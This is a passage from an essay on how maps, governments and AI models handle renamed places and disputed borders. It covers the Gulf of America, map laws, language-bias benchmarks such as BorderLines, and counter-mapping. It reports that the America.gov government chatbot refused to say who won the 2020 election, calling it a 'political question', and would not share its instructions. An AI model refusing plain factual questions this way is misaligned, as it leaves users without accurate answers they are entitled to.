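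Scholars were slower to change. Teixeira da Silva and Nazarovets (2025), in *Gulf of Mexico or Gulf of America?*, searched Scopus, a large index of research, on 27 August 2025. They found the new name in the title, abstract or keywords of 22 documents, and the old name in 32,783. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it compares seven months of papers with many decades of them. They didn't count how many papers published since February used each name, which would have been a fairer test.

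Teixeira da Silva and Nazarovets also read the first 150 of 645 Google Scholar results and listed the papers that used "Gulf of America" as a plain statement of fact. They count 46, though two appear twice in the list. Many of the papers added "formerly known as the Gulf of Mexico". All the listed papers had at least one author at an American institution. Teixeira da Silva and Nazarovets write that researchers whom the federal government employs or funds have to use its terminology, so this isn't evidence that American scientists prefer the name.

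### Laws about borders and rules about answers

Other governments go further than Trump did and regulate everyone who publishes a map. In India, anyone who publishes a map of the country that doesn't match the Survey of India's maps faces up to six months in prison, a fine or both under the Criminal Law Amendment Act of 1961, as amended in 1990. The reason can only be inferred from a neighbouring clause, which punishes people for questioning India's frontiers in ways likely to harm the country's safety or security. In 2021 the government stopped requiring licences for most private mapping but kept the Survey's boundaries as the standard for political maps.

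China's Map Management Regulations, in force since 2016, rely mainly on approving maps in advance. Publishers must draw the national boundary according to the state's standard map, submit most public maps for review, and print the review number on them. Online map companies must keep their map servers in China. The State Council says the regulations are meant to protect sovereignty, security and national interests, develop the mapping industry, and serve the economy and the public.

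Under either law, a publisher can commit an offence by accurately mapping who runs a territory, because the authorities check maps against the state's claims. India's official maps, for instance, include land that Pakistan and China administer.

China has extended this approach to AI models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". They must also prevent output that, for example, incites people to overthrow the socialist system, undermines national unity or spreads false and harmful information. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model by means such as further training, and report the matter. The government says the rules are meant to support the healthy development of the technology and to protect national security, the public interest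 and citizens' rights.

In 2024 the cybersecurity standards committee published guidance that set test thresholds for these duties. A developer should keep at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. The developer should also keep at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and geography, and the model should refuse no more than 5% of those. A developer therefore can't satisfy the guidance by training a model to avoid everything sensitive, because the model has to give acceptable answers to some politically important questions.

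In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. He argued that ideological agendas make models less accurate, citing, for example, image generators that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Truthfulness includes giving priority to historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. Neutrality means that a developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the requirement to disclose such judgements by releasing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

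The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies in December 2025. An analysis in Lawfare criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own performance and for demanding little of companies that already have contracts. The analysis also finds the requirement to be truthful hard to interpret. That requirement is clear enough for measured facts but much less clear for names. "Gulf of America" is the correct federal name and "Gulf of Mexico" is the usual English one, so a model could truthfully give either if it made clear which kind of name it was giving. The neutrality principle doesn't settle which one should come first.

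The Chinese and American governments both mention truth or falsehood in their rules for AI models. But a Chinese company that breaks the rules can lose the right to offer its service to the public, while an American company risks losing federal contracts and can still sell the same model to everyone else.

### How a new name reaches a model

Trump's order did not mention AI models, and GNIS doesn't feed directly into what most of them have learned. A new name can reach a model's answers through the deployer's instructions, retrieved pages or new training text.

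The fastest way to change the name a model uses is to instruct it. A deployer can add a line telling the model to write "Gulf of America", and it will probably do so in its next answer. The renaming order covers federal communications, so an agency's chatbot should presumably use the new name.

A changed name reaches answers through retrieval once the search program finds new pages and ranks them highly. Which name the answer uses then depends on whose pages come first. A search that returned the GNIS entry would favour the new name, and one that returned stories by the Associated Press or Reuters would favour the old one. FlowingData (2025) found both names even on the United States Geological Survey's own site, which gave "Gulf of America" as its main heading for the gulf, with a link to "Research in the Gulf of Mexico" underneath.

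A new name reaches a model most slowly through training text. As the example of Equatorial Guinea's capital showed, a model without other clues tends to reproduce the balance of names in its sources. On the day Teixeira da Silva and Nazarovets searched, Google Scholar returned about 1.8 million results for "Gulf of Mexico", or roughly 2,800 for each result with "Gulf of America". The new name had gained 480 results in about three months. At that rate it would need more than 900 years to catch up, even if nobody used the old name again. Web pages are more numerous than research papers and change faster, and developers can give recent text more weight. But an ordinary model will probably keep using "Gulf of Mexico" for a long time unless someone intervenes.

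A model will also learn to associate the names "Gulf of Mexico" and "Gulf of America", because so much of the new text mentions both. A model trained on hundreds of sentences containing "formerly known as the Gulf of Mexico" can explain the dispute well even if it never uses the new name by default. News organisations that kept the old name may therefore influence models more than Google Maps did, because developers collect ordinary text such as news articles in bulk, whereas Google's software draws a map label on the screen for each user.

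The wording of a question can also affect which name appears in the answer. Before Apple officially changed its maps, a user who searched for "Gulf of America" saw that name over the water, while the information panel still described the Gulf of Mexico, according to The Map Room's *More Reactions to 'Gulf of America'* (2025). Similarly, a model can easily repeat whichever name the user typed. A test for the default answer therefore needs a question that contains neither name, such as "What is the body of water south of Louisiana called?"

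No one appears to have published a systematic test of this kind for the Gulf. The closest is a small check by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, which asked six chatbots for the capital of Israel. All but Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, qualified their answers, even though the United States recognised Jerusalem as the capital in 2017. The group regards this as dodging a simple question, but the result suggests that chatbots don't automatically treat a decision in Washington as settled fact. Similarly, Brookings researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that all but Grok had changed little as politics in Washington shifted. But quizzes about opinions are only indirect evidence about names.

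A proper test would ask several models the Louisiana question in English and Spanish, from American and Mexican locations, with search on and off. If the new name appeared only with search on, retrieval would be the likely cause. If it appeared with search off but only for American users, an instruction or some other use of the user's location would be more likely, since a model's training is the same in both countries. Lake Ontario would make a good second case because many current models must have finished training before it was renamed.

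### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot for finding government information and services. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out that this did not change the legal definition.

Associated Press reporters tested America.gov that day. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the site contradicted the president on several subjects. It answered that recent global warming came largely from human emissions and that official sources did not show widespread fraud changing the outcome of the 2020 election. It also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, a year after Trump had signed an order to rebrand the department as the Department of War.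 It may have used the older name because older documents outnumber newer ones, but this may equally be a correct reading of the law, since the order added a secondary title and did not change the statutory name.

The chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the 2020 election, it replied that it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and criminal convictions. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the next day the chatbot declined to discuss past elections but still corrected one of Trump's claims about inflation under President Biden.

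Lotz (2026) found that the answers also differed from person to person in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*. At about 9:15 that morning, the chatbot refused to tell her who had won. A colleague in New Jersey got refusals too, but one in Arkansas was told that Biden had won and given the electoral votes. Another user, in Florida, got different responses to "Who won the 2020 election?" and to a question about what federal sources say. By the time her article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was again telling Lotz that Biden had won.

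Nobody has shown who or what caused these changes. Fortune ran the Associated Press story under a headline that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but Weissert's account of the tests does not establish that. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate information. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's restrictions.

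The experts she consulted suggested several possible causes. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested that questions about the election might fall near the limit of what the model treats as political, so that it would answer or refuse them more or less at random. Gemini and Grok might also handle them differently, and the site reuses some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that it could be chance but said someone might have designed the restrictions to suit the president or his party.

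Several users received some version of the sentence that the chatbot does not provide "political commentary", a small clue that the refusals came from a written instruction or a separate filter. But the site's operators could have written such an instruction long before the launch. Stored answers could explain why two people got different replies at the same moment, but a single stored refusal couldn't have lasted from Tuesday afternoon until Wednesday morning, so the system must have produced new ones.

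A tester could have narrowed this down by repeating one question many times. Suppose 20 new conversations before the launch event had all produced an answer, and 20 afterwards had all produced a refusal. If the chatbot had been refusing at random half the time throughout, the probability of that pattern would be 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The tester would have had to avoid stored answers, since 20 copies of one reply count as one result. Even then, the pattern would show only that something had changed. An official might have edited the instructions, or an engineer might have switched more questions from one model to the other.

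Trump's order on neutral AI is of limited help here because it is aimed at the companies that supply models. If an agency writes its own instruction not to discuss elections, the vendor has not built in a partisan judgement. The agency would at least have the text to publish. The General Services Administration (GSA) has proposed standard contract terms for AI systems that count system prompts as "data inputs", whether the government submits them or others create them for it. When Lotz asked the chatbot for its instructions, it replied that it could not share them.

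The restrictions will matter more in 2027, when the government plans to let people complete applications through the site, such as enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. A person who gets a refusal about the 2020 election can look the answer up elsewhere in seconds, but may not realise it when the site's answers about a benefit change from one day to another.

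### What outsiders could check

Gruber and Lotz both compared what people in different places saw on their screens. This method worked for Apple's maps because a label depends on a few stable things, mainly the user's country. If three people in France send the same screenshot, a fourth will very likely see the same name. The Axios staff's screenshots showed that America.gov's answers varied, but not why they varied or what another user would see, because each reply might depend on the wording, the model, a stored answer or chance.

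Outsiders could also check the Gulf's new name against documents at almost every step. The president's order, the Secretary's instruction, the GNIS entry and Google's statement of its policy are all public. They show that the name applied to the American shelf in the order but to the whole gulf by the time it entered the register. The main gap in the record was Apple's missing policy, and screenshots filled much of it.

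Outsiders had the America.gov chatbot's replies and a general statement from the White House. A dated record of the chatbot's instructions and of which model answered each question would have let reporters test most of the explanations they were given. OpenStreetMap already keeps a comparable record for the Gulf, where anyone can look up who changed its name, when, and what the entry contained before.

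## How maps and models handle disputed borders

Borders can be harder to map than names, because two or more governments may each claim the same land, and a mapmaker looking for an authority to settle the matter will then find more than one. When Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico, Mexico could object to the name without anyone doubting whose coast was whose.

Mapmakers usually mark a contested border as disputed, draw it where one country's control actually ends, or show different borders to people in different countries. Language models give all three kinds of answer, often without anyone having decided which kind they should give.

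### Dashed lines, lines of control and local borders

According to Google's *Understand country borders and names*, a dashed grey line on Google Maps marks a disputed boundary. But Google uses the same line for boundaries set by treaty but not finalised in law, and for boundaries that every state involved uses without a treaty. A reader therefore can't tell from the line alone whether a boundary is disputed or just not formally settled.

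Google draws dashes around Ceuta and Melilla, two Spanish cities on the North African coast that Morocco claims. Faouzi (2026), in *Google Maps Marks Ceuta and Melilla Borders as 'Disputed'*, calls the cities "occupied" and writes that Google reserves the dashes for frontiers it treats as disputed, but Google's own key doesn't define them that way. The next week, El Pueblo de Ceuta's *Una asociación reclama a Google que revise las líneas fronterizas* (2026) reported that an association had asked Google to revise the lines. A petition to the European Parliament calls for a solid line and for the European Commission to examine whether the dashes comply with the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. García (2026), in *La Eurocámara mantiene abierta la petición*, reports that the petitions committee has kept it open. The headline of Qué!'s *Google Maps dibuja la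 frontera de Ceuta y Melilla* (2026) describes Brussels as "already investigating", but an open petition is only a request for an investigation.

OpenStreetMap's volunteers try to show everyone the same borders. They follow the "on the ground" principle, which for a street means using the name on the sign. For borders, the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Information for officials and diplomats of countries and entities with disputed territories* (2013) says they record the set that is "most widely internationally recognised and best meets realities on the ground", which generally means physical control. Anyone who objects can take the data and substitute another border.

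This policy's two tests, recognition and control, give the same line along most of the world's borders, but different lines in many of the disputes for which people need a rule. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Disputed territories* lists how contributors have handled particular cases. The map follows control in Taiwan, showing it separately because it governs itself, although most governments recognise only the People's Republic of China. It follows recognition in Georgia, showing Abkhazia and South Ossetia as part of the country although Russian forces took them in 2008. The map places the summit of Mont Blanc in both France and Italy. It also places Perejil, an islet from which Morocco and Spain both agreed to withdraw their soldiers, in both countries.

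Crimea has caused the most trouble. In June 2014, a few months after Russia annexed the peninsula, OpenStreetMap's Data Working Group, which settles disputes between contributors, put it inside both Russia and Ukraine, so the map has a national border at each end of the peninsula. The group later ruled that Crimea should follow the control rule like other places, and one contributor complained that it had sided with Moscow. McCann (2018), in *OSMF silently sides with Russia?*, replied that anyone who disliked the rule should propose another for people to discuss. The foundation then reversed the ruling without explaining why, so Crimea remains an exception.

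Google shows some borders differently depending on where the user is. Boise State Public Radio (2014) reported that Google's Russian site showed an international boundary between Crimea and Ukraine, its Ukrainian site a thin provincial one, and its American site a dotted line. A Google spokeswoman in Russia said the company follows local laws on borders. The Week's *Google Maps marks Kashmir's outlines as disputed when seen from outside India* (2020) reports that users in India saw Kashmir as fully Indian, while those elsewhere saw a dotted outline.

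Laws like India's explain only some of these differences. infoDOCKET's *Google Redraws the Borders on Maps Depending on Who's Looking* quotes a Washington Post investigation in which people familiar with Google's decisions said that diplomats, policymakers and the company's own executives also influenced those decisions. Miranda Bogen gave a commercial reason in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Google Maps*, arguing that users offended by how Google drew their country's borders would switch to Bing or Apple Maps. Smaller companies can now buy maps with local borders from MapTiler, which supplies maps to other websites and offers to redraw them to a chosen country's policy "in one click".

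### What BorderLines measures

An AI model doesn't draw borders as a map does, so researchers have to ask it which country a territory belongs to. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) introduced BorderLines, the test that most later work starts from. They took a list of territorial disputes from the English Wikipedia as of May 2023 and kept those that were current, concerned land, and involved at least two countries, which left 251 territories. For each territory, they wrote a multiple-choice question, such as "Is Ceuta a territory of A) Spain or B) Morocco?", and translated it into the main language of every claimant, with English as a control. This produced 726 questions in 49 languages.

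The basic measure is the concurrence score, which compares two answers:

CS(*a*, *b*) = 100 if *a* and *b* name the same country, and 0 if they don't.

Li and colleagues calculate several scores from it. The reference answer is the country that controls the territory according to Wikipedia, which for Ceuta is Spain. In the paper's opening example, the model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English, and "Morocco" in Arabic.

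| Score | What it compares | Result for Ceuta |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | The English answer with the reference answer | 100 |
| Controller score (Con) | The answer in the controlling country's language with the reference answer | 100 |
| Non-controller score (Non) | The answers in the other claimants' languages with the reference answer, averaged | 0 |
| Consistency | Every pair of answers, averaged | 33.3 |
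| Relative bias | (Con − Non) / Non | Undefined |

Consistency is 33.3 because only one of the three pairs matches. The relative bias score is meant to measure how much more often a model names the controlling country when asked in that country's language. For Ceuta, calculating it requires dividing 100 by zero. With two claimants, Con and Non can each be only 0 or 100 for a single territory, so the formula gives zero, minus 100% or no result. The score is useful only when Con and Non are averaged over many territories. For GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, the averages were 76.9 and 63.2, a gap of 13.7 points. Dividing that gap by 63.2 gives a relative bias of about 22%. The gap means that, on balance, changing the language moved the answer towards the controlling country in roughly one territory in seven.

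The formula divides by Non, so the same gap produces a larger relative bias in a model with a lower Non score. BLOOM-7.1B, an open model from 2022, had a Non score of 36.9, so a gap of 13.7 points would have given it a relative bias of 37%. A comparison between models should therefore report the two averages as well as the ratio.

Because the reference answers come from Wikipedia, the bias score leaves out 90 territories for which its list named no single controller, including some of the most contested. Models also learn from Wikipedia, so a high recall score may partly reflect memory of the article. Li and colleagues chose the word "concurrence" over "accuracy" because the territories are in dispute, but the question is also ambiguous. "Is this a territory of Spain or Morocco?" could mean "Who governs it?", which a visitor can observe, or "Whose is it by right?", which depends on whose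 decision the person answering accepts. A model that always took the second meaning could answer consistently and still disagree with the reference answers.

The researchers also told GPT-4 to begin its reply "As a UN peacekeeper", which cut the relative bias from 21.6% to 10.2%. Telling it to speak as a citizen of the claimant country raised the bias to 33.8%. The peacekeeper instruction helped mostly because GPT-4 named the controlling country more often in the other claimants' languages. That makes its answers more consistent, but not obviously neutral. For territories where Wikipedia listed no controller, the same instruction made answers less consistent, and the score fell from 65.6 to 56.3.

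The instruction to answer as a peacekeeper backfired for the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries regard as Syrian. GPT-4 had answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, with a note about Syria's recognised ownership. As a peacekeeper, it answered "Israel" in Hebrew and "Syria" in Arabic. The original notes were probably the most informative part, but the scoring counted only the country name.

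### Where the differences come from

A model might favour a country because its developer trained it on that country's text, or because the user asked in that country's language. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) tried to separate these causes by testing four small models from South Korea, China, Japan and the United States, plus GPT-4. In the first phase, they asked 70 factual questions in four languages, such as "What is your country's name?" The answers depended mostly on the language of the question. This is to be expected because a model has no country, and the language is the only clue to which country the user means.

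The second phase covered four East Asian disputes, two of them over territory: the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, and the islands that Japan calls Senkaku and China calls Diaoyu. The researchers asked each model four kinds of question about each dispute in four languages, for a total of 64 questions. The model's origin mattered more in this phase, at least for some models. When the researchers made the Korean model choose an owner for Dokdo, it chose South Korea in all four languages. The Japanese model did not clearly favor Japan.

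The form of the question also mattered. The Korean model took no side in 12 of its 16 answers to open questions about the four disputes, but when it had to choose between two countries, it always chose one. Kim and Kim recorded only one answer to each question, so any single result could be chance. They also grouped balanced answers, refusals and irrelevant replies together as "invalid".

Another drawback of forcing a choice is that some models agree with almost anything. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, corrected for this by asking about each statement and its reverse. For example, one statement was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other was the opposite. Suppose a model's real position on the first statement is *s* and its habit of agreeing adds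 *a* to every score. The model scores *s* + *a* on the first statement and −*s* + *a* on the reverse. Changing the sign of the second score gives *s* − *a*, and averaging that with the first score gives *s*. The habit of agreeing cancels out unless the model agrees more readily with some claims than with others.

One study tested 11 models on seven topics in American–Chinese relations, using statements in English and Mandarin worded in both pro-American and pro-Chinese directions. Each version was run 64 times per model, for 19,712 responses, scored from −2 for the most pro-Chinese answer to +2 for the most pro-American. Wording the statements both ways corrected for models' tendency to agree. Counting agreement alone would have misjudged both Mistral's model and Alibaba's Qwen. Mistral's model agreed with more statements than any other, but its average position was 0.05, close to neutral,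 while Qwen averaged −0.73.

All 11 models gave more pro-Chinese answers in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points. The shift in Portuguese was only 0.12, so most of the effect was specific to Mandarin. The developer's country mattered about as much as the language, and it mattered most on Taiwan, where the American models averaged +0.82 and the Chinese ones −0.68. The study is better evidence about political leanings than about borders, because only two of its seven topics, Taiwan and the South China Sea, are about territory, and its statements on Taiwan were about what would keep the peace, not who owns the island.

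Language also matters among people whose countries are not party to a dispute. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked three recent models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine ten times each in 112 languages, which produced 67,200 scores. Half the statements favoured Russia and half Ukraine, including a pair on which country has the better claim to Crimea. The balance is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so it also cancels out a general tendency to agree.

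The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Across 35 countries, the average result correlated at 0.57 with the share of people who view Russia favourably. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text in many languages, but he didn't examine that text. A model might also understand smaller languages such as Sango poorly and give scores nearer the middle of the scale, which would look like weaker support for Ukraine.

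Asking a model to be fair does little. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, each with two national viewpoints, and asked which was correct. On events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 81.0% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer free of stereotypes, it did so 83.3% of the time, a difference of one answer out of 42 (14 events, three runs each). When they told the same model that it was a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese view 95.2% of the time. These disputes were about history, but the contrast probably applies to borders too, because a patriot's position is easy to work out, while a model asked to be unbiased has to decide for itself what an unbiased answer is.

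The person who writes a test of how models handle a dispute may also have a position on it. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. An answer failed automatically if it contained certain phrases, including "province of China". Read literally, this rule would fail a model for accurately reporting that Beijing calls Taiwan a province of China.

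Ko's headline result, that 15 of the 17 models differed by language, also conflicts with the paper's scores. At least four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 Max) got the same results in both languages, so at most 13 can have differed. Some of the remaining differences were a single question out of ten, while DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ten questions can't establish a developer's intentions, so they don't support Ko's reading of the Chinese models' poorer English scores as a sign of deliberate propaganda for foreigners.

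### What retrieval changes

*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tests how retrieval affects a model's answers about disputed territories. The researchers gave models the BorderLines questions along with ten Wikipedia passages chosen by a search program. In one version, all the passages were in the language of the question. In another, the program could choose passages in English or any claimant's language.

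Passages in several languages helped more than passages in the user's language alone. The bias score of Command-R, which was trained to use retrieved documents, fell from 28.7 to 12.2 with passages in the user's language and to 5.9 with passages in several languages. Its consistency rose from 64.2 to 74.3 and 78.7, respectively. Passages in the user's language lowered GPT-4o-mini's consistency from 78.6 to 71.7, presumably because Spanish and Arabic speakers were now getting answers from different encyclopaedias.

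Consistency is a poor goal on its own. The models were most consistent overall when the search program gave everyone passages in English only, because answers based on the same pages tend to agree. But few Moroccans would accept the English Wikipedia as a fair way to settle the dispute over Ceuta.

The models also followed the retrieved documents closely. GPT-4o-mini's answers on Crimea favoured Russia without retrieval but consistently favoured Ukraine with it, as did most of the retrieved passages. When the researchers gave the models passages in a language other than the user's, the bias reversed. A deployer worried about a model's training could correct some of its answers by choosing which documents it retrieves, and a government that controlled the search index could use the same method for its own purposes.

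A model's answer can depend on the language of the question as well as on the documents it receives. The Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, have six claimants. GPT-4o received the same neutral English passage twice, once with a question in Vietnamese and once with a question in Chinese. In Vietnamese, it answered that the islands belong to Vietnam and called Vietnam's claims well established. In Chinese, it said they belong to China and cited the Chinese administration there.

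English speakers may gain the least from multilingual retrieval. When the question was in English, about 94% of the retrieved passages were also in English, even though the program could select passages in other languages. A developer could require a minimum number of passages in each claimant's language. Requiring equal numbers for each side would be harder, because people and GPT-4o often disagreed about which side a passage supported.

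*Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) describes a different remedy, in which the model reasons through the conflicting documents before it answers. Compared with ordinary retrieval, this improved GPT-4o's results on BorderLines by 15% and 19.6% on two measures of agreement with the country that controls the territory. But a model could do well on both measures by learning to apply OpenStreetMap's control rule.

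### One answer, a local answer or both claims

A developer could deliberately adopt any of the mapmakers' methods for a question such as which country Ceuta belongs to. Under a single-answer policy, every user would read "Spain". A localised answer would depend on the user's country or language, so a user in Madrid might read "Spain" and one in Rabat "Morocco". An attributed answer would name the country behind each claim, as in "Spain governs Ceuta, and Morocco claims it."

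If a map or model gives everyone the same answer, people can argue about that answer in public. If the rule is to show who controls the territory, anyone can also check the answer by finding out whose officials stamp passports at the crossing. Delivery firms and weather services need a rule like this, since a parcel can go through only one customs office. But a rule based on control leaves out people who fled an occupation, and one based on recognition leaves out people like the residents of Somaliland, which has run its own affairs since 1991 with almost no recognition from other governments.

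A control rule can also reward conquest. A contributor writes in *OSM is just political* that the supposedly neutral rule "echoes the logic of the aggressor". This is a good objection to using control to decide whose land it is, because an army could then change the answer. The objection is much weaker when the question is who governs the land, because a false answer wouldn't help people under occupation and could put a traveller in danger.

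Localised answers let a company operate in countries whose laws conflict, and they spare users a map they find insulting. But they also let a government get the answer it wants without persuading anybody, and they hide the disagreement from users who would have wanted to know about it. In *See how borders change on Google Maps depending on where you are*, Yanofsky gives the example of Arunachal Pradesh, which India administers and China claims. Its borders look different depending on the viewer's location, so each user gets a map that seems to confirm what their government says, with no sign that their neighbours see a different one.

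Models make localisation worse because their answers can change with the user's language, which is a poor guide to what the user believes or where they live. Many Ukrainians speak Russian as a first language, and an Arabic speaker in Ceuta may be a Spanish citizen who has never lived anywhere else. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch accept that users may want answers suited to their culture, but argue that such tailoring is less desirable for facts about territory. That seems right, because a Spanish speaker may reasonably want Spanish place names, but their language shouldn't determine whether they hear about Morocco's claim.

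Attributed answers work better for chatbots, which have room for a second sentence. Someone in Madrid and someone in Rabat can both accept that Spain governs Ceuta and Morocco claims it, while still disagreeing about who is right. Such an answer also separates the observation of who controls a territory from governments' decisions to make or recognise a claim. It is less useful for filling in a form with one box for "country". It can also leave out groups that have no government to speak for them. BorderLines, for example, counts only claimants on an international list of countries.

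The tests could also discourage answers that say who makes each claim. BorderLines reduces each reply to one country, Kim and Kim count a balanced reply as invalid, and some accurate reports of what Beijing says would contain Ko's banned phrases. Training a model to do well on these tests would teach it to stop explaining the dispute.

Governments could exploit attribution too. If a model listed every claim, a state could get even a weak claim into millions of answers by announcing it. Developers therefore need a way to decide which claims to include and how to describe them.

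### When listing claims misleads

False balance means presenting two positions as equals when the evidence or support for them is very uneven. The petition about Ceuta and Melilla in effect accuses Google of this. Google's dashed borders correctly show that Morocco claims the cities, but they also suggest that control is uncertain. Nobody doubts that Spain governs the cities, and even Faouzi concedes this by calling them "occupied". A solid line would hide Morocco's claim, so Google could instead use a separate symbol for land that one state governs and another claims. An AI model can include both facts in a sentence.

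Listing competing claims can also mislead when the user asked about something else. If a lorry driver asks which country's customs officers work at Ceuta, the model should answer "Spain's". Replying that Spain and Morocco both claim the city would be true but wouldn't answer the question.

In other cases, listing the claimants leaves out how much support each claim has. "Russia and Ukraine both claim Crimea" is accurate, but it omits that the United Nations General Assembly affirmed in 2014 that Crimea was part of Ukraine. But a model that relied on recognition alone would give a very poor account of who runs Taiwan, because most governments recognise only Beijing.

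Some disputes are barely active. OpenStreetMap's list includes Lake Constance, where Germany, Austria and Switzerland have never agreed on a border. According to a note beside the entry, this misrepresents the situation because all three countries are happy to treat the area as shared. A model that began its description of the lake with three rival positions would wrongly imply a conflict.

OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Proposal talk:Mapping disputed boundaries* also discusses several thresholds for how much recognition a self-declared state should need before the map records its claims. Requiring recognition by at least two members of the United Nations would exclude Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises. Requiring six would also exclude Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, but a map has to include a line or leave it out. An AI model's answer can state that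 only Turkey recognises Northern Cyprus and let readers judge how much that recognition matters.

For most territories, a sensible default answer would state who governs the place and since when, then who else claims it, and then roughly how many governments accept each position. The order matters because many people will read only the first sentence. The answer also needs a date, since both control and recognition can change.

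An auditor could test for such answers by adapting BorderLines to use an open question in each language instead of a forced choice. The auditor would record the country named as in control, the claimants named, and any statement about recognition, then compute the concurrence score separately for each item. If the Spanish, English and Arabic answers all named Spain as governing Ceuta, but only the Arabic one mentioned Morocco's claim, the model would score 100 for consistency on control and 33.3 on claimants. The developer would then know that the model can produce Morocco's claim but omits it in Spanish and English.

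## Counter-maps, rival datasets and rival models

A developer could read such a score and still leave Morocco's claim out of the Spanish answer. People who object can ask for a correction, or make their own map, dataset or model and try to get others to use it. Geographers call the making of rival maps counter-mapping, and they have tracked for years how ministries and courts treated some of these maps.

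### How villagers in Kalimantan borrowed the state's methods

Bellone, Engel-Di Mauro and colleagues, in *Mapping as tacit representations of the colonial gaze*, credit the term to two writers of the 1990s, Edward Said on Palestine and Nancy Peluso on Indonesia. Peluso (1995), in *Whose Woods Are These?*, studied Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, where the government had been granting forest to logging companies since the late 1960s. Officials worked from maps that took no account of who already used the forest. They also kept poor track of the forest itself. A 1990 United Nations study found that they had allocated 57.9 million hectares to loggers, more than the 43.3 million hectares of production forest that existed.

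Many of the forest rules of the Dayak, the island's main Indigenous peoples, concerned trees and their products more than land. Someone who planted or tended a fruit tree left it to their children, and a neighboring tree might belong to a different set of relatives. The state accepted many claims to single trees. Peluso argues that this was partly because it could still claim the land under them.

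In the early 1990s the conservation group WWF, two Indonesian government bodies and outside researchers began recording village claims in Kayan Mentarang, a reserve of 1.6 million hectares near the Malaysian border. *Mapping Customary Land in East Kalimantan, Indonesia* (Sirait, Prasodjo, Podger and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team collected oral histories, made sketch maps of how people used the land, fixed points on the sketches with satellite positioning, and used mapping software to lay the result over the official maps.

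Peluso reports that in one village, about two thirds of the land was forest that the villagers protected. They kept one part for the village council's building projects and another for widows and orphans. They gathered firewood, resin and fruit in most of the rest, and farmed about 4%. The forestry department had never checked the ground, and had assigned more than half of the village's land to the nature reserve and a timber company. All the fields fell inside one or the other, although they contained neither mature hardwood nor the species the reserve was meant to protect. More forest would have stayed standing under the villagers' map than under the government's plan.

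The satellite coordinates made the village map harder to dismiss, because officials used the same system and could compare the map with their own point by point. Peluso thinks Indonesia's heavy spending on mapping technology had made the state somewhat vulnerable to people who learned to use it. But accuracy didn't guarantee acceptance. The government already had newer, more accurate forest maps of its own, which the foresters disliked because the maps reduced the territory they controlled.

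The first result was disappointing. Someone asked the forestry minister to give the reserve a status that would allow traditional uses, but the logging company was also asking for a road through it, and the minister refused both requests. The government did make Kayan Mentarang a national park in 1996. Changing the boundary of a timber concession would have been much harder, and the loggers had powerful friends in the ministry.

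Other projects began with Indonesian organisations, which raised their own money and hired the experts. Peluso still doubted that ordinary villagers would ever control this kind of mapping, because computers and training cost too much in poor areas. Whoever had the equipment would also have some influence over which local people's views the map included.

### A village's map before an international court

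In 1992 the people of Awas Tingni, a Mayangna village in the forests of eastern Nicaragua, sketched the land they claimed. *Cartography, territory, property* (Wainwright and Bryan, 2009), by two geographers who have made maps for Indigenous land cases, follows that sketch and the later maps. The villagers first used the sketch to negotiate a logging contract. Lawyers then hired an anthropologist, Theodore Macdonald, to document how the village used its land and to draw a better map. Before he had finished, the government gave a Korean-financed company a concession over 63,000 hectares that the village claimed.

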